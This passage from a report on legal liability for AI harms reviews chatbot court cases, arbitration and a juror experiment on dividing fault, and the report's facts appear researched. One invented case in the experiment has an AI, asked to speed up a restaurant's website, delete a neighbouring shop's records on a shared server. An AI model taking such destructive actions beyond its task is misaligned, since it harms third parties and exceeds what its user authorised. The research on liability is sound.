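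|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | The business that ran the chatbot | Any supplier of the chatbot | Tribunal ordered payment in February 2024 |
| Mobley v. Workday | The supplier of the screening software | The employers | Hearing on the group claims due on March 9, 2027 |
| Garcia v. Character.AI | The platform provider, its founders and Google | The users who wrote the characters | Dismissed after a settlement in January 2026 |

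None of these cases is between a small business and its own AI platform, so none tests the contract between them. A business would have little reason to sue if its contract limits what it can recover to a year's subscription fees. The contract may also require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. In October 2024, a federal court paused a lawsuit against Microsoft over its Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, so that the dispute could go to arbitration.

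But platform providers cannot always rely on their standard terms. Bot Mutiny reports that a federal judge refused to send a dispute over xAI's automatic subscription renewals to arbitration because the notice of terms on the sign-up page was not conspicuous enough. A club secretary who clicked past a similar notice might try the same argument against a liability cap. That argument would be less likely to work for a company that had negotiated its contract.

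### Blaming a machine that cannot pay

Court records contain little evidence of how jurors see the AI itself, because it is not a legal person and cannot be a defendant. The experiment in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* studied this question with 199 Americans recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers first taught them three tests for legal fault: whether the person acted without reasonable care, whether the harm would probably not have happened without that conduct, and whether the harm was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four invented cases, each involving a $100,000 loss.

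| Case | What happened | Answers that gave the AI some of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan clones an influencer's voice with AI and other software, and a scammer uses one of the recordings to extort money from her husband | 16% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignores the AI's advice to see a doctor, follows a friend's suggestion to fast, and ends up in hospital | 10% |
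| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI, whose maker trains on uploads by default, and other users extract parts of it | 40% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website, and it deletes a neighbouring shop's records from their shared server | 37% |

In every case the victim sues both the person who used the AI and the company that developed and ran it. The paper calls this company the "deployer", but it corresponds to the platform provider in this report.

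In the first phase, participants assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the AI company, the user and the AI. In the second, the researchers told them that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. In the third, participants learned how the law turns fault into payments and divided the fault again, while a calculator showed what each party could owe.

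Of the 190 participants who passed the attention check in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One participant assigned it 65% of the fault in the data-loss case and put no separate blame on the company, which the participant said "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". People who saw the AI systems they use every day as able to think or feel were hardly more likely to give the AI some fault.

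Participants had to move that blame somewhere in the second phase. Three of them had given identical answers in the manuscript case, with 10% for the author, 40% for the company, 35% for the editor and 15% for the AI. They then went three different ways:

| Participant | Author | AI company | Editor | What happened to the AI's 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | 35% | The company took all of it |
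| B | 12% | 47% | 41% | Everyone's share grew in proportion |
| C | 25% | 30% | 45% | The author and editor took all of it, and part of the company's share too |

One measure of shifted blame is based on the company taking the AI's whole share. By this measure, B and C both shifted blame to the author and the editor, as did 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. The other measure is based on everyone's share growing in proportion, so it counts C but not B, and gives 27% of 95 answers. The 27% is better evidence that jurors turn against the people involved, because many of the answers counted only by the first measure had just scaled up the earlier shares. Some of the shifts may also be ordinary inconsistency, as people who divide blame twice often change their minds a little.

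The 73% matters more to anyone who thinks a company is responsible for its AI's faults as an employer is for an employee's. Courts add the employee's and employer's shares of fault together. In a Pennsylvania case the paper cites, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for 64%.

The comparison with an employee is less clear when a non-expert has built the system. In the experiment, one company both made and ran the AI, so it would be responsible whether the law treated the AI as an employee or as a product. A letting agent's chatbot does the letting agent's work, so the comparison with an employee suggests that the letting agent is responsible, as it did with Air Canada. Product law suggests that the platform provider that made the software is at least partly responsible. Jurors would have to choose between the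 two, which the experiment did not ask anyone to do.

### Joint and several liability

When blame shifts from one defendant to another, the amount the victim loses depends on which of them can pay. Many American states use proportionate liability, under which each defendant pays only its own percentage of the damages. The EU's product liability directive uses joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the full amount from any one liable defendant.

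The paper gives the example of an injury with $100,000 in damages for which the victim is 1% to blame, a rich defendant 1% and a poorer defendant 98%. Under proportionate liability, the rich defendant owes $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant.

Applied to the three participants above, the two rules give the author these amounts if the editor has no money:

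| Participant | Proportionate liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| A | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| B | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| C | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Joint and several liability protects the author when the editor cannot pay, but not when the participant blames the author. The $15,000 difference between A and C in the last column comes entirely from blame placed on the author. In 23 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the extra blame went only to the victim, so the rule would not have helped.

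The paper proposes joint and several liability only for unintended harm that cannot be divided up and that two or more parties caused by deploying or using generative AI without reasonable care. States that normally use proportionate liability could adopt this as an exception. Nevada and Oregon already make such an exception for certain kinds of pollution.

The proposal covers people who use AI as well as the companies that sell it, so a non-expert with savings or insurance could have to pay more than their share of the damages. For example, if a jury put 10% of the fault in the data-loss case on the restaurant owner and the AI company had gone bankrupt, the shop could collect its entire award from the restaurant.

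### Whether the rule sways jurors

One objection to such a rule is that jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. The third phase tested this. A random two-thirds of the participants learned a rule under which a small change in fault can greatly change the payment. Some learned about joint and several liability, either in its plain form or in a version that applies only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault. Others learned either a rule that denies compensation to a victim with any fault or a rule that denies it to a victim with half or more. The remaining third learned only rules without this effect.

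Few participants changed their answers enough to cross the threshold. Among those who learned a rule with a jump, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the other group. None of the people who crossed it mentioned the money when explaining why. One raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, now assuming that the company had led the editor to think the manuscript was safe. Another lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same reasons as before.

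The result is reassuring but imprecise. Under plain joint and several liability, the share of answers that put some fault on the company rose by only 0.6 percentage points, but the data are consistent with a rise of up to 7.5 points. The researchers did not tell participants whether the user could pay, because courts generally keep such evidence from jurors. Real jurors may still guess that a restaurant owner has less money than an AI company. They also hear lawyers argue for days and must agree on a verdict, while the participants read one paragraph and decided alone.

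### A builder between the company and the victim

The experiment leaves out the most common arrangement on app and chatbot platforms, in which a non-expert builds something with one company's tools and offers it to others. The paper treats the developer and deployer of an AI system as one party on the grounds that both are likely to be corporations, which can divide responsibility by contract beforehand or in a settlement afterwards. This is plausible for Microsoft and OpenAI, but the letting agent had no chance to negotiate and may have accepted a contract that makes the agent responsible for nearly everything.

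The restaurant owner in the experiment is the closest match to a non-expert deployer, since he has no technical skills and trusts an AI with a job he could not do himself. But he wanted the AI to fix his own website and did not offer it to customers. Jurors might be harsher on a business that offers the public a chatbot it does not understand.

Another result suggests they might be lenient. The researchers compared pairs of parties who had both contributed to a harm by accident. In 84% of pairs, the party with more of a duty or ability to prevent the harm got at least as much of the fault, compared with 58% when the same shares were shuffled at random. By that logic, the tennis club's secretary, who could not read the code, should get less blame than the platform provider. At a trial, however, the provider's lawyers would point out that its terms made the customer responsible for reviewing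 the code and that the club could have hired a reviewer.

Researchers could test which argument persuades jurors by adding the club to the experiment as a fourth party. Half the jurors could read that the secretary had accepted the platform's terms, and the other half that the platform had published the members' phone numbers without a warning. The original experiment cost about $3,000.
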